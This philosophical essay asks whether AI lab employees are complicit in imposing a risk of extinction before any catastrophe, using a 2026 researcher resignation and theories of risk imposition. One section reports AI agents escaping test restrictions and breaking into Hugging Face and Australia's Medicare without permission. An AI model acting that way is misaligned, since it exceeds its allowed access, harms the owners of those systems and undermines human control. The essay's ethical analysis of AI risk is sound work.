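# Complicity in imposing a risk of catastrophe before any catastrophe has occurred

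## The question and its terms

Complicity means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by helping, encouraging or taking part in it. The usual examples have a victim, as when a getaway driver helps rob a bank or an accountant hides a fraud. Complicity in a risk is a harder case. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Their critics, including some who have worked there, accuse the labs of endangering everyone alive. The catastrophe they fear has not happened and may never happen. If the accusation is right, do the people who work at the labs already share in a wrong, or does that depend on whether the catastrophe happens?

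On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, most of that time at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he said that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that Anthropic staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly as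 they would. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work, which extended his accusation from the companies to their employees.

Two of his colleagues answered almost at once, and neither disputed the danger. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In posts collected in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote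 in a personal capacity that developers carry on despite the risk, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing developers who would be less careful. He had signed an open letter in favour of slowing down. He said he stays because he does safety research and hopes it will make extinction less likely.

Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) was unimpressed, because Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei had just published an essay that proposed pacing AI development without halting it.

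All of these people were describing a gamble, and none was reporting an injury. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the corners a company cuts later, once it is under pressure to race. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low but feared a superintelligence that might arise when AI systems start to improve themselves.

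The harm has not happened and may never happen. If Hubinger's "more than 10%" is taken as 15%, his estimate implies an 85% chance that humanity will still be alive at the end of the decade. So if a lab does wrong only when the harm occurs, even someone who fully believes the warning should expect the charge of wrongdoing to be false.

### What "no harm has yet occurred" means

AI systems have already done some damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission, PBS reported. The announcements came about a week apart. OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had limited internet access for that test as a precaution, but the agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps) got out anyway, according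 to DW. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. He believed at that stage that it had reached no personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

None of this is the catastrophe, which means human extinction or something comparable, such as a permanent loss of human control to AI. "No harm has yet occurred" means that no harm of that kind has yet occurred. The break-ins raise a separate and more familiar question, about complicity in a completed harm with an identifiable victim. Someone who helped to build the agent that broke into Hugging Face may be complicit in that break-in, but it would not follow that the same person is complicit in exposing humanity to extinction.

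The incidents do bear on the size of the risk, but people interpret them differently. Marks cited the break-outs to show that AIs "frequently severely misbehave" and that developers cannot program them to do otherwise. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, traced them to a narrow kind of set-up, in which a company gives an agent hacking tools, removes the guardrails from its underlying model, puts few checks on what it may execute and lets it run unsupervised for days. If Newport is right, they are evidence about that set-up but only weak evidence about AI in general. This offers limited reassurance, because he also thinks the labs have made this kind of agent central to their plans.

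### Risks, principals and accomplices

Someone who burns garden waste on a dry, windy afternoon imposes a risk on the neighbours. Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm without their agreement. If the fire burns out by evening and nothing else catches, the risk was a pure risk, meaning one that never led to the harm. Nobody could have known that during the afternoon, and people who judge the labs today likewise cannot know whether the risk the labs impose will turn out to be pure.

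Suppose a building firm puts up scaffolding over a pavement and leaves out half the ties to save a day's work. The firm is the principal, the agent that commits the main wrong. The foreman who signs the inspection sheet, knowing that the ties are missing, is complicit, because he helps the firm commit the wrong and so shares responsibility for it. In the dispute about AI, the lab is the principal, and the question is which of its employees, if any, are like the foreman. Philosophers disagree about what complicity requires, including whether the risked harm has to occur.

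Imposing a risk is often permissible. An ambulance driver who runs a red light endangers the people at the crossing but has an excellent reason to do so. Philosophers call an act a pro tanto wrong if it is wrong unless something justifies it. For example, breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto wrong, and stopping to help at a road accident justifies it. The claim that risking is wrong in itself is plausible only in this pro tanto form, since otherwise even ordinary driving would be forbidden. A lab can therefore admit to imposing a risk and still have a defence.

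### Wrong, blame and debt

Whether an act is wrong, whether the person who did it is to blame, and whether that person owes anyone anything are separate questions. Suppose a babysitter gives a child a biscuit with nuts in it because his parents mistakenly told her he had no allergies. Because he is allergic to nuts, giving him the biscuit was wrong, but she is not to blame. Now suppose a father rushing his bleeding daughter to hospital knocks the mirror off a parked car. He did nothing wrong and is not to blame, but he owes the car's owner a replacement mirror.

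The participants in the quarrel of September 2026 mixed these judgments. Coxon was judging the companies' conduct when he wrote that they were gambling with people's lives. Newport was assigning blame when he wrote that "all of this should make you angry". Coxon's appeal to his former colleagues was about what they ought to do next, and he could have made it without blaming any of them. An engineer who trusted her managers' assurances might have had a part in a wrong but deserve very little blame for it, and a researcher who has done nothing wrong might still owe the public a frank account of what he has seen.

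### The drunk driver who gets home

A man drives home drunk along a busy road. He drifts over the centre line twice, but no car is coming either time, and he gets home without hurting anyone. Has he wronged anyone?

On an ex ante account, the driver wronged the people he drove past. Views of this kind hold that a risky act is right or wrong because of the risk at the time of acting, whatever follows. His driving was wrong from the moment he pulled out, and it would have been no more wrong if he had killed a cyclist. On an ex post account, a risky act wrongs people only if the harm comes about, so he wronged nobody. People who hold this view can still call him selfish and support taking away his licence to protect other people on the road in future. They deny only that the people he drove past last night have a complaint against him.

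The two accounts differ over a friend who knew how much the driver had drunk and handed him the car keys. If the ex ante account is right, there was a wrong that night in which the friend could share, whereas on the ex post account there was none. There would have been one on that account too if a cyclist had come round the bend a few seconds earlier.

### The argument

The case against lab employees puts the lab in the driver's place and the employee in the friend's. It has four premises.

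1. Imposing an unjustified risk is a wrong whether or not harm follows.
2. Frontier labs impose an unjustified risk of catastrophe.
3. One can be complicit in a wrong that has hurt nobody.
4. Employees contribute to the labs' wrong with the required knowledge.

So employees can be complicit now, before any catastrophe and even if none ever comes.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the labs are already committing a wrong. Under premise 3, other people can share in a wrong of that sort, and under premise 4, employees do. Premises 1 and 3 are general ethical claims, so someone who thinks AI is harmless could accept them. Only premises 2 and 4 depend on facts about AI.

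The conclusion is only that the lab's employees can be complicit, because premise 4 might be true of a researcher who trains the next model and false of a cook in the company canteen. Some theories also require more of an accomplice than a knowing contribution. To show that a particular employee is complicit, one would have to look at what that person does and knows.

Anyone who holds an ex post account rejects premise 1. On that view, the labs may be foolish to risk a catastrophe, but they wrong nobody by doing so until it occurs.

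Most of the public dispute has been over premise 2, and much of it over whether the risk is real. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". The Next Web noted that some researchers put the chance of extinction at effectively zero because they think the field is not heading for the jump in capability that the warning assumes. Axios cited, without endorsing them, other critics who suspect the labs of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour the biggest companies. That suspicion fits Coxon poorly, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he told Axios that he still has equity in OpenAI. Newport also has to reject premise 2 as it stands, because he does not believe that agents built on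 language models can become superintelligent by themselves. Yet he accuses the labs of "disregard for the safety of the general public" over lesser harms, and he would probably accept the premise if "serious harm" replaced "catastrophe".

Someone could also accept that the risk exists but deny that it is unjustified. Coxon attributed to Anthropic the reasoning that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be the people who take the danger seriously. If that is true, the lab looks more like the ambulance driver than the drunk driver. But Marks said that AI developers generally believe they have less responsible rivals, and they cannot all be right, since the least responsible lab has no less responsible rival. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is trying its best bears on how much the company is to blame, but a company can try its best and still run an unjustified risk.

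An opponent of premise 3 can concede that the labs are acting wrongly now. The objection is that accomplices are responsible for what the principal brings about, and that the labs have not yet brought about anything of the relevant kind for which an employee could be responsible.

Marks is best understood as rejecting premise 4, at least in his own case. He accepts that the danger is real and does not claim that the labs are right to run the risk. But he hopes that his research makes the catastrophe less likely, and if it does, he may be reducing the risk rather than adding to it. Coxon, whose work on pretraining helped make models more capable, could hardly have used this defence. Other employees might say that their part is too small to count, that a replacement would be doing the same job within a month, or that they never believed the warnings. This last defence is less plausible for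 managers than for new recruits if Marks is right that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

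## Views on which imposing a risk is wrong even if nobody is hurt

A man on a night train finds a stranger asleep in the seat opposite. He loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. He does it for fun and never does it again, and she wakes knowing nothing about it.

Philosophers have discussed versions of this case for decades because it contains little besides the risk. The man does not touch the passenger, frighten her or change her plans, yet hardly anyone thinks what he did was all right. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, adds that it has the marks of a rights violation, since no amount of fun could justify it, another passenger could have used force to stop him, and the state could punish him severely. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to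 wrongful pure risking*, observes that it is harder to say why it was wrong. The reason matters for the labs because an explanation that fits a man with a gun may not fit a company that builds software in the hope that it won't kill anyone.

### Is the risk itself a harm?

Perhaps the man did harm the passenger, because being at risk is bad for a person whatever the outcome. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, points out that harm already plays a large part in moral and legal theory. Many people think that the state may restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and many theories measure the strength of a right by how badly its holder would fare if others ignored it. If risks are harms, these theories already apply to the train case.

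The main defenders of this idea use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harming people as setting back their legitimate interests. The relevant interests are things like health and freedom from coercion, which people need whatever else they want from life. So the defenders have to identify an interest of this kind that the man set back by pulling the trigger.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, proposed the most direct candidate, an interest in avoiding risk. On Rowe's account of the argument in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), people generally prefer not to face a chance of harm, and a thwarted preference leaves them worse off. An unwanted risk therefore lowers their welfare even if they never hear of it. Finkelstein means objective risk, which does not depend on anyone's beliefs. On the train, the objective risk depends on how often a revolver loaded like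 this one fires.

Preferences are a weak basis for an account of harm, because people often want things that are bad for them. Bowen imagines wanting a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. Counting only the preferences that people would have if they knew all the facts would fix this, but a passenger who knew all the facts would know that the chamber was empty and would have no reason to mind. Bowen thinks that Finkelstein's side can avoid this problem by supposing that the passenger knows everything about the gun and nothing about the outcome. He still concludes that risk is harmful in a small range of cases at most. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, has since defended the preference-based account, while conceding that it is widely unpopular.

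John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues that imposing a risk on someone harms them by taking away safe options. He starts from Joseph Raz's view that people are autonomous only if they have enough acceptable options. In an example that Rowe repeats, someone lays a trap on a path. A walker who takes another route is never hurt, but while the trap was there she had one fewer safe route, and so a little less autonomy. Oberdiek treats a bullet that narrowly misses someone in the same way, because one step to the left would have been fatal.

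A 2013 review of Oberdiek's argument on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, objects that risk "limits" options only in a metaphorical sense. The wrongdoer may leave the victim every choice she had and merely make a bad result more likely. It is hard to find an option that the sleeping passenger lost. She could have slept on, sat up or gone to the dining car, and because the chamber was empty, she would have been safe whichever she did. *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) gives a starker case, in which someone shoots at a person in a coma. The victim has no freedom of movement to lose, but the act is still wrong. Placani also thinks that Oberdiek's explanation misses the gravity of such acts. The survivor of an attempted murder would complain that someone had tried to kill her, not that she had lost the option of stepping to the left.

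Placani appeals to dignity, which she treats as an interest in being respected as an equal. She argues that making someone a target denies them that standing and so harms them before any shot is fired, whether or not they know about it. She calls this a "seed-harm", from which a worse harm may grow. If the worse harm comes, it absorbs the first, so a man who breaks his leg doesn't count as harmed twice, once by the fracture and once by the earlier risk of it.

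Placani's argument, however, is about people who intend harm. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag race course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if a driver got hurt. If the man on the train only wanted a thrill, he looks more like Martin than like an assassin. The labs also look more like Martin, since Coxon accused them of gambling with people's lives, not of trying to end them. Placani accepts that reckless risks can damage dignity too, but she leaves open which ones do.

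Rowe thinks that all three proposals fail, because a risk by itself cannot interfere with anyone's interests. Suppose that risk is a matter of belief. In one of his cases, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench, and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. As far as she knows, there is a one-in-six chance that Adam will die. That chance exists only in her beliefs, which cannot make his bench unsafe in the way that a trap makes a path unsafe.

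Rowe thinks that objective risk is not in itself a harm either. He imagines a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to a gun that points at Adam and fires if number 13 comes up. If the risk harms Adam, it must do so while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk before Beth starts the machine and the matter is settled at the draw. But suppose that somebody can predict the draw perfectly and sees that 13 will not come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe infers that the tumbling balls do Adam no harm.

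Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe misunderstands objective risk. Stefánsson takes it to be the confidence that an ideal reasoner would have, given all the relevant knowable facts. Risk in this sense is like temperature, which can make it unsafe for Beth to go for a run whether or not she has looked at a thermometer. If a perfect predictor of the lottery is possible, the ideal reasoner would share its prediction, so Adam was never at risk and the example does not support Rowe's objection.

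This may save the claim that some risks are harms, but it does little to show that the passenger was harmed. The cylinder had stopped by the time the man pulled the trigger. Anyone who looked inside could have seen that the gun would not fire, so an ideal reasoner would have put the risk at zero. Stefánsson could place the harm earlier, while the cylinder was spinning. But if the spin was predictable too, there was no harm on this view, and the man's conduct seems no better as a result.

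Rowe also uses the example of the blank against Placani, arguing that Beth affronts Adam's dignity just as much with a gun that could not have hurt him. The affront must therefore come from what she does, whether or not it creates a risk.

Maheshwari's *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) distinguishes two things people may mean when they call risk a harm, which helps explain why the idea is so tempting. The first is that risk is a constituent of harm, so that being at risk already makes a person worse off. The second is that risk causes harm, such as distress. She argues that the first claim fails, whether it rests on preferences or on autonomy, and that the second is true only in a narrow range of cases. If the man had written to the passenger the next day, she might have given up night trains or started to sleep badly at home. Those would have been harms, but he did not write.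 Later fear cannot explain why pulling the trigger was wrong, because if it did, he would have acted less wrongly by keeping quiet.

### A right against risk

People can wrong others without harming them, for example by reading a friend's diary and putting it back unnoticed. Rowe thinks that Beth wrongs Adam, but that such acts are less wrong than they would be if risks were harms. The most common explanation of a harmless wrong is that it infringes a right.

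In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) described claims that people have on one another, each of which limits how others may behave. One is a claim against bodily intrusion, which anyone who hits a person with a log without consent infringes. Another is a claim against being harmed, which she treated separately because it does not follow from the first. The man on the train never touched the passenger and, if Rowe is right, never harmed her, so he infringed neither claim. A further claim against being put at risk would explain how he could still have wronged her. Thomson argued against such a claim, although Bowen notes that she saw its appeal.

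The main difficulty with a right against being put at risk is that almost every act carries some risk. Smith's example is making toast, which could start a fire and kill the neighbour, though the odds may be one in billions. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, warns that an unqualified right against risk would require "drastic restrictions on our freedom of action". Driving is a better test because it does kill people. Everyone who drives to work puts cyclists and pedestrians along the route at some risk of death. If each of them has a right against this, and infringing a right is always wrong, then nobody may drive.

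One solution is to say that people have a right only against risks above a certain threshold. One ordinary trip poses only a tiny risk to any one pedestrian, so the careful driver infringes no rights. The one-in-six risk on the train is far above any sensible threshold.

The size of the risk to each person is a poor guide to why drunk driving is wrong. A sober commuter who passes the same house every day for years may well endanger its owner more, in total, than a drunk driver who passes once. We could count each of the commuter's trips separately, but then anyone could stay under the threshold for wrongful risk by dividing a large risk into smaller ones.

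In another of Smith's cases, the threshold is one in 500,000, and a man picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its chambers, and fires it at a sleeping victim. The chance that he kills the victim is about one in 600,000, which is under the threshold. It still seems that he may not do this for fun and that a bystander may stop him. In a further case, which Smith takes from David McCarthy, someone has to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond that he shares with his neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure to a harmful dose. If he dumps it in the river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance, and the odds are better than even that at least one of them gets a harmful dose. With a threshold between those two figures, using the pond infringes the neighbour's rights and using the river infringes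 nobody's, which is surely the wrong answer.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that imposing any risk, however slight, infringes a right, but he thinks the infringement can be justified. He uses two of Thomson's ideas to argue against her conclusion. The first is that an act can infringe a right and still be permissible. Suppose that you are away on holiday, and I suddenly need a little of a drug that you own to save my life. I may take it, but I then owe you compensation, which suggests that I infringed a right of yours. The second is that infringing a right is permissible if it does enough good to outweigh the burden on the person whose right it is.

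McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of ten units of harm counts the same as one unit of certain harm. A Sunday drive that gives Jones, who lives by the road, a one-in-a-million chance of death therefore needs very little good to justify it, and the driver's pleasure is enough. Speeding needs a stronger reason, such as getting help for a critically injured passenger. The drunk driver who got home safely imposed a much larger risk than a sober driver would have, and saved only the price of a taxi. At least for driving, this approach works better than a threshold.

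McCarthy's account works less well on guns. He imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on Jones using a revolver with a million chambers and a single bullet, and who enjoys it as much as a Sunday drive. The risk is the same too, but only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy suggests that the shooter intends to impose the risk, while the driver merely foresees it. Smith is unconvinced, and imagines a man with a broken toaster who is offered a slice of toast if he will play low-risk roulette on his neighbour. The man wants only the toast, yet his conduct is hardly better than that of someone who enjoys the risk. Smith instead separates two notions of risk, one linked to probability and the other to what is normal.

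Another complaint, which Smith calls the "cheapening of rights" problem, is that a right is not worth much if wanting toast can justify infringing it. Steigleder avoids this by building the justification into the right itself. On his view, people have a right that others not expose them to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons", and drivers have their own right, within limits, to do things that endanger others, so a careful driver infringes nobody's rights. McCarthy would object that a right against impermissible treatment explains nothing until someone says which treatment is permissible. Steigleder tries to specify this by asking whether a general permission would reduce the well-being of the people at risk too much, or a general ban would restrict everyone's freedom too much. A ban on all driving plausibly restricts freedom too much, but a ban on drunk driving does not.

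McCarthy and Steigleder thus disagree about whether a careful driver infringes a right, but neither thinks she does anything she ought not to do. Only a disagreement on this second point would matter for the labs.

Some philosophers would explain why the man on the train acted wrongly without appealing to a special right against risk. On the account in Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm's *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), he wrongs the passenger by treating her in a dominating way, since he has her life at his mercy. Maheshwari's later paper gives a simpler explanation, that risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong. This is close to what most people would say about the train, that he could have killed her. It also explains why the seriousness of a risk depends on what the person risks doing. If the man had played the same game with a water pistol, it would have been a prank. The explanation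 also allows for driving, since the reasons against killing pedestrians count against every trip, but the benefits of driving can outweigh them.

Maheshwari's explanation seems to me the most natural one for the train, because it does not require the passenger to have lost anything. A sceptic can still ask how the wrongness of killing could explain why an act that killed nobody was wrong. She answers that killing is wrong as a type of act, whether or not anyone died that night.

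### A risk to billions of people who do not notice it

Most of the eight billion people whom a superintelligence might kill have probably never heard of Coxon's warning. If he is right about the danger, they are in the passenger's position, and the rival explanations differ widely on what the labs are doing to them.

On Finkelstein's view, the labs are already harming everyone who would rather not face the risk, but not a person who would gladly accept it in exchange for new medicines. Her view also requires the risk to be objective, and there is no data on how often superintelligences kill everyone. Rowe notes that people typically cannot tell whether they are imposing an objective risk, or how large it is. Oberdiek's account concerns lost options, so he would have to name one that a rice farmer in Laos has lost because of a training run in California. He might reply that all the farmer's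 options have become less safe, but her daily life is unchanged. If the harm lies only in fear, the labs harm only the people who worry. A lab could then do less wrong by hiding the danger, and Coxon's posts would have added to the harm.

Rights against risk apply more easily here, because they do not depend on what anyone notices. If the right covers only risks above a threshold, the odds matter a great deal. The chemical in the river would probably poison only a few of the people downstream, but extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it is as high as the risk that it happens. If Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is right, AI development as a whole exposes every living person to odds not very far from those on the train. If the true figure is one in a million, the risk to each person may fall below the threshold, and then the labs infringe nobody's rights, even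 though the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 8,000. McCarthy would instead count eight billion infringements, and the labs would need a benefit large enough to justify them. Steigleder would ask whether the labs had sufficient reasons for imposing the risk. Maheshwari's explanation applies at any odds, since killing everyone is clearly wrong, but she too allows that benefits can outweigh a risk.

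Defenders of premise 1 in the case against lab employees need only claim that imposing a risk without justification is wrong, whether or not harm follows. They need not show that the farmer in Laos is worse off today, or answer the question McCarthy and Steigleder discuss of whether making toast infringes a right. Someone can accept the claim and still deny that risks are harms, as Rowe does when he says that Beth wrongs Adam with a gun that could never have hurt him.

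## Views on which the wrong depends on the harm

Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore (2002) argue in *Negligence in the Air* that people have rights against being harmed but not against being put at risk. On their view, Beth behaved terribly and deserves blame, but she did not wrong Adam, because nothing happened to him.

On this ex post account, only harm wrongs people, so a driver who gets to the office without hitting anyone has wronged nobody. This is a large advantage over views that include a right against risk, which have to explain why making toast or driving to work does not violate it. The account also fits private lawsuits for carelessness, which people can usually bring only after they have suffered harm. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (Fried 2012), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argue that this requirement protects liberty. Most people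 sometimes drive worse than they should, and the law gives them a "buffer zone" in which nobody can sue them for it until someone gets hurt.

### Fault without a wrong

Hurd and Moore think that how risky an act is depends on what the person assessing it knows, leaving aside whatever real chance there may be in subatomic physics. If somebody tosses a coin and covers it with her hand, the people around the table would give heads a 50% chance, but a child who glimpsed the coin would not, even though the coin is the same for all of them. God would see only certainties. On their view, when Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at more than 10% and another researcher puts it at zero, each is describing his own evidence rather than something the labs are doing to other people.

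Hurd and Moore infer that risking cannot be a wrong. In their view, a person who is hit only by a risk has been hit by "nothing at all". Someone who takes an unreasonable risk is culpable, or blameworthy, for how he responded to what he knew. The criminal law could punish him, but it would be punishing culpability alone. They make an exception for victims who know of the danger, because fear is a kind of harm.

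Placani quotes a shorter argument that Hurd had given in 1996. Hurd argued that to risk is always to risk something. If the man on the train risked the wrong of killing the passenger, then the killing is the wrong, and it would be circular to say that the risking is wrong too. Placani answers that there can be two wrongs, one in the act and another in its outcome. That seems right, as complicity shows. Helping with a robbery is one wrong and the robbery is another, and people don't ordinarily find it circular to say that it is wrong to help someone do wrong.

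The argument from ignorance is harder to answer. Stefánsson's ideal reasoner may show that people can be mistaken about the size of a risk, but not that a risk does anything to the person who bears it. Still, some acts seem to wrong people because of what the agent believes. A man tells his sister that their late father's bank account is empty so that he can keep the money. Unknown to him, the bank has already taken the last of it to pay a debt, so his statement is true. His sister has lost nothing and acquired no false belief, yet he seems to have wronged her by trying to cheat her. Hurd and Moore could reply that he too is merely culpable, but it is hard to believe that his sister has no complaint.

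Stephen Perry, another philosopher of law, also denies that risks are harms, but his view is much easier to reconcile with the case against lab employees. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), he argues that an event harms people only if it leaves one of their core interests, such as life or health, worse off than before. People also have an interest in not being put at risk of injury, but only because they have an interest in not being injured. Perry's "strong intuition" is that acting against such a derived interest is not harming. Placani objects that he reaches this conclusion by assuming from the start that risking sets back no core interest. She thinks it can set back an interest in dignity.

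Perry's other reason is what he calls the "peculiar epistemic character" of risk. As the student law journal *Lex Loci 2013* summarises the puzzle, someone with full information in a deterministic universe could tell from the outset whether the harm would occur. If so, the one-in-six "risk" to the passenger on the train reflected only people's ignorance about the gun. If harm means that her life went worse than before, it is hard to see how other people's ignorance could have harmed her.

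Yet Perry accepts that people can have a right not to be put at risk. Rights often protect derived interests, because that is usually a good way to protect the core ones. In his example, a woman promises a man that she will turn a pirouette at a certain time. The man will never find out whether she did it and has made no plans that depend on it. If she doesn't do it, he is no worse off, but she has still violated his right. Someone could therefore accept everything Perry says about risk and hold that the labs are wronging people today. Premise 1, that imposing an unjustified risk is a wrong whether or not harm follows, conflicts only with the stronger claim that Hurd and Moore make.

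### The doctor with three drugs

What a person ought to do given all the facts can differ from what she ought to do given her evidence. Suppose a babysitter gives a child a biscuit that makes him ill, though nothing his parents told her gave her a reason not to. Given all the facts, she ought not to have given it to him, but given her evidence, she did nothing wrong. Ex post accounts fit most naturally with judging by the facts, since one of the facts is whether harm will follow. By that standard, a lab that risks everyone's lives and causes no harm may have done what it ought to have done.

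In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case that many philosophers take to show that the evidence matters more. A doctor has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it but not quite cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot find out which.

She should obviously prescribe drug A, and an expected value calculation gives the same answer on any sensible numbers. If a full cure is worth 10, partial relief 8 and death minus 10,000, drug A scores 8, while B and C each score half of 10 minus half of 10,000, or minus 4,995. But given all the facts, she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. Drug A is the only one of the three that she can be certain she ought not to give in this sense, so trying to do what she ought would mean ruling out the only sensible choice. And if she picked B on a whim and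 the patient recovered, she would have done exactly what she ought. Most people would say instead that she did something appalling and was lucky.

Someone who judges acts by the facts can reply that prescribing A is wrong but blameless. A decent doctor would then knowingly commit a small wrong, leaving a rash half-treated, to avoid an even chance of committing an enormous one. This reply is coherent, but it is odd to say that the doctor acts wrongly when she knows exactly what she is doing, needs no excuse and deserves only praise. Anyone who gives it also concedes that she should base her prescription on her evidence.

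Jackson's case concerns what the doctor ought to do, whereas the ex post account concerns whether she has wronged anybody, so the case alone does not refute the account. Someone could hold that she ought not to have prescribed B and also that her patient, now cured, has no complaint. The case supports premise 1 if "wrong" there means something people ought not to do given their evidence, but a defender of the ex post account can still reject the premise if a wrong requires a victim whose right someone has violated.

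### Judging an act before its outcome

Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that theorists who judge conduct only after harm has occurred have misunderstood the problem. She argues that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct, viewed before and after the outcome. Someone deciding whether to drive through a town can consider only what is likely to happen. If her trip is wrong only if it turns out to hurt someone, she can't learn whether it is wrong until it is too late to stay at home. Fried concludes that such a theory is not a theory of action at all. She also finds it ironic that people who care so much about rights adopt a view that leaves victims to settle for compensation afterwards.

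Fried illustrates the problem with an imaginary vaccine against AIDS, which a regulator approves after weighing the costs and benefits. In its first year the vaccine is estimated to save thousands of lives, and it kills one person. Suppose a court rules that the company broke a "duty not to injure" when that person died. Whether the company should keep selling the vaccine depends on what this duty means. If it means only that the company must compensate the family, the company can pay them and keep selling. If it means that the company should never have sold the vaccine, the court is condemning something that saves thousands of people for each one it kills. Fried thinks that many theorists confuse the question of whether someone must pay compensation with the question of whether they should have acted at all, because these theorists take private lawsuits as their model. Such suits normally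 require harm because the person suing wants compensation, and without a loss there is nothing to compensate.

Hurd and Moore answer the charge that their view gives no guidance. They argue that a duty not to cause harm and a duty not to impose unreasonable risks are equally hard to follow, because complying with either requires the same estimate of how likely an act is to cause harm.

This is true of the estimate, but the driver then has to decide how much risk is too much. Nearly everything she could do has some chance of hurting someone, so she needs a principle about which risks she may take, and a duty to cause no harm doesn't provide one. Hurd and Moore have such a principle, the familiar test that an act is negligent if the harms it risks outweigh the reasons for doing it. They treat failing the test as a fault in the agent and not as a wrong to anyone. This distinction makes little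 difference to someone deciding whether to drive, or whether to go on working at a lab. It matters more to an accuser, who wants to know what the lab has done to other people and who shares responsibility for it.

### Complicity that waits on the outcome

If a lab wrongs nobody unless its work ends in catastrophe, is a researcher now training its next model complicit in anything?

Perhaps she is not complicit, because there is no wrong yet for her to share. On this view, if the catastrophe comes in six years, she will become complicit then, even if she left after two. Later events often change what people can truly say about earlier ones, without changing the past. If a man shoots his rival on Monday and the rival dies on Friday, nobody can truly say before Friday that the man has killed him, although the shot doesn't change.

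If her work this afternoon is permissible now and the catastrophe later makes it impermissible, then she both was and was not permitted to do it. Saying that the work was permissible for six years and wrong after that does not remove the contradiction. A parking permit can expire while the car is still parked, but this afternoon's work will be long over by then, so whether she was permitted to do it cannot change.

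Hurd and Moore avoid this problem. They discuss *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 New York case in which a railway employee helped a passenger carrying a package to board a moving train. The package, which contained fireworks, fell and exploded, and Mrs Palsgraf was hurt some distance along the platform. They argue that helping the passenger was wrong at the time because it was already true that doing so would injure her, even though the injury had not yet happened. They think this is mysterious only if one agrees with Aristotle that there are not yet any facts about whether a sea battle will take place tomorrow.

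If statements about the future are already true or false, a later event can make a past act wrong without changing it, because the act was wrong all along. The researcher is then already either complicit or not, though nobody can know which. Her complicity is undetermined only if statements about contingent future events are not yet true or false, as Aristotle is usually read as holding.

An employee who accepts this view can agree with everything Coxon says about the danger and reply that she is probably not an accomplice to anything. The chance that she is complicit in causing extinction is no higher than the chance of extinction itself, and is probably lower, because another developer might build the fatal system. In that case she would never have been complicit, unless her own lab had helped cause the disaster, for example by speeding up the race.

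Similarly, the man on the train could say, before pulling the trigger, that he had a five in six chance of wronging nobody. On this account he would be correct, which seems to me a strong reason to doubt the account.

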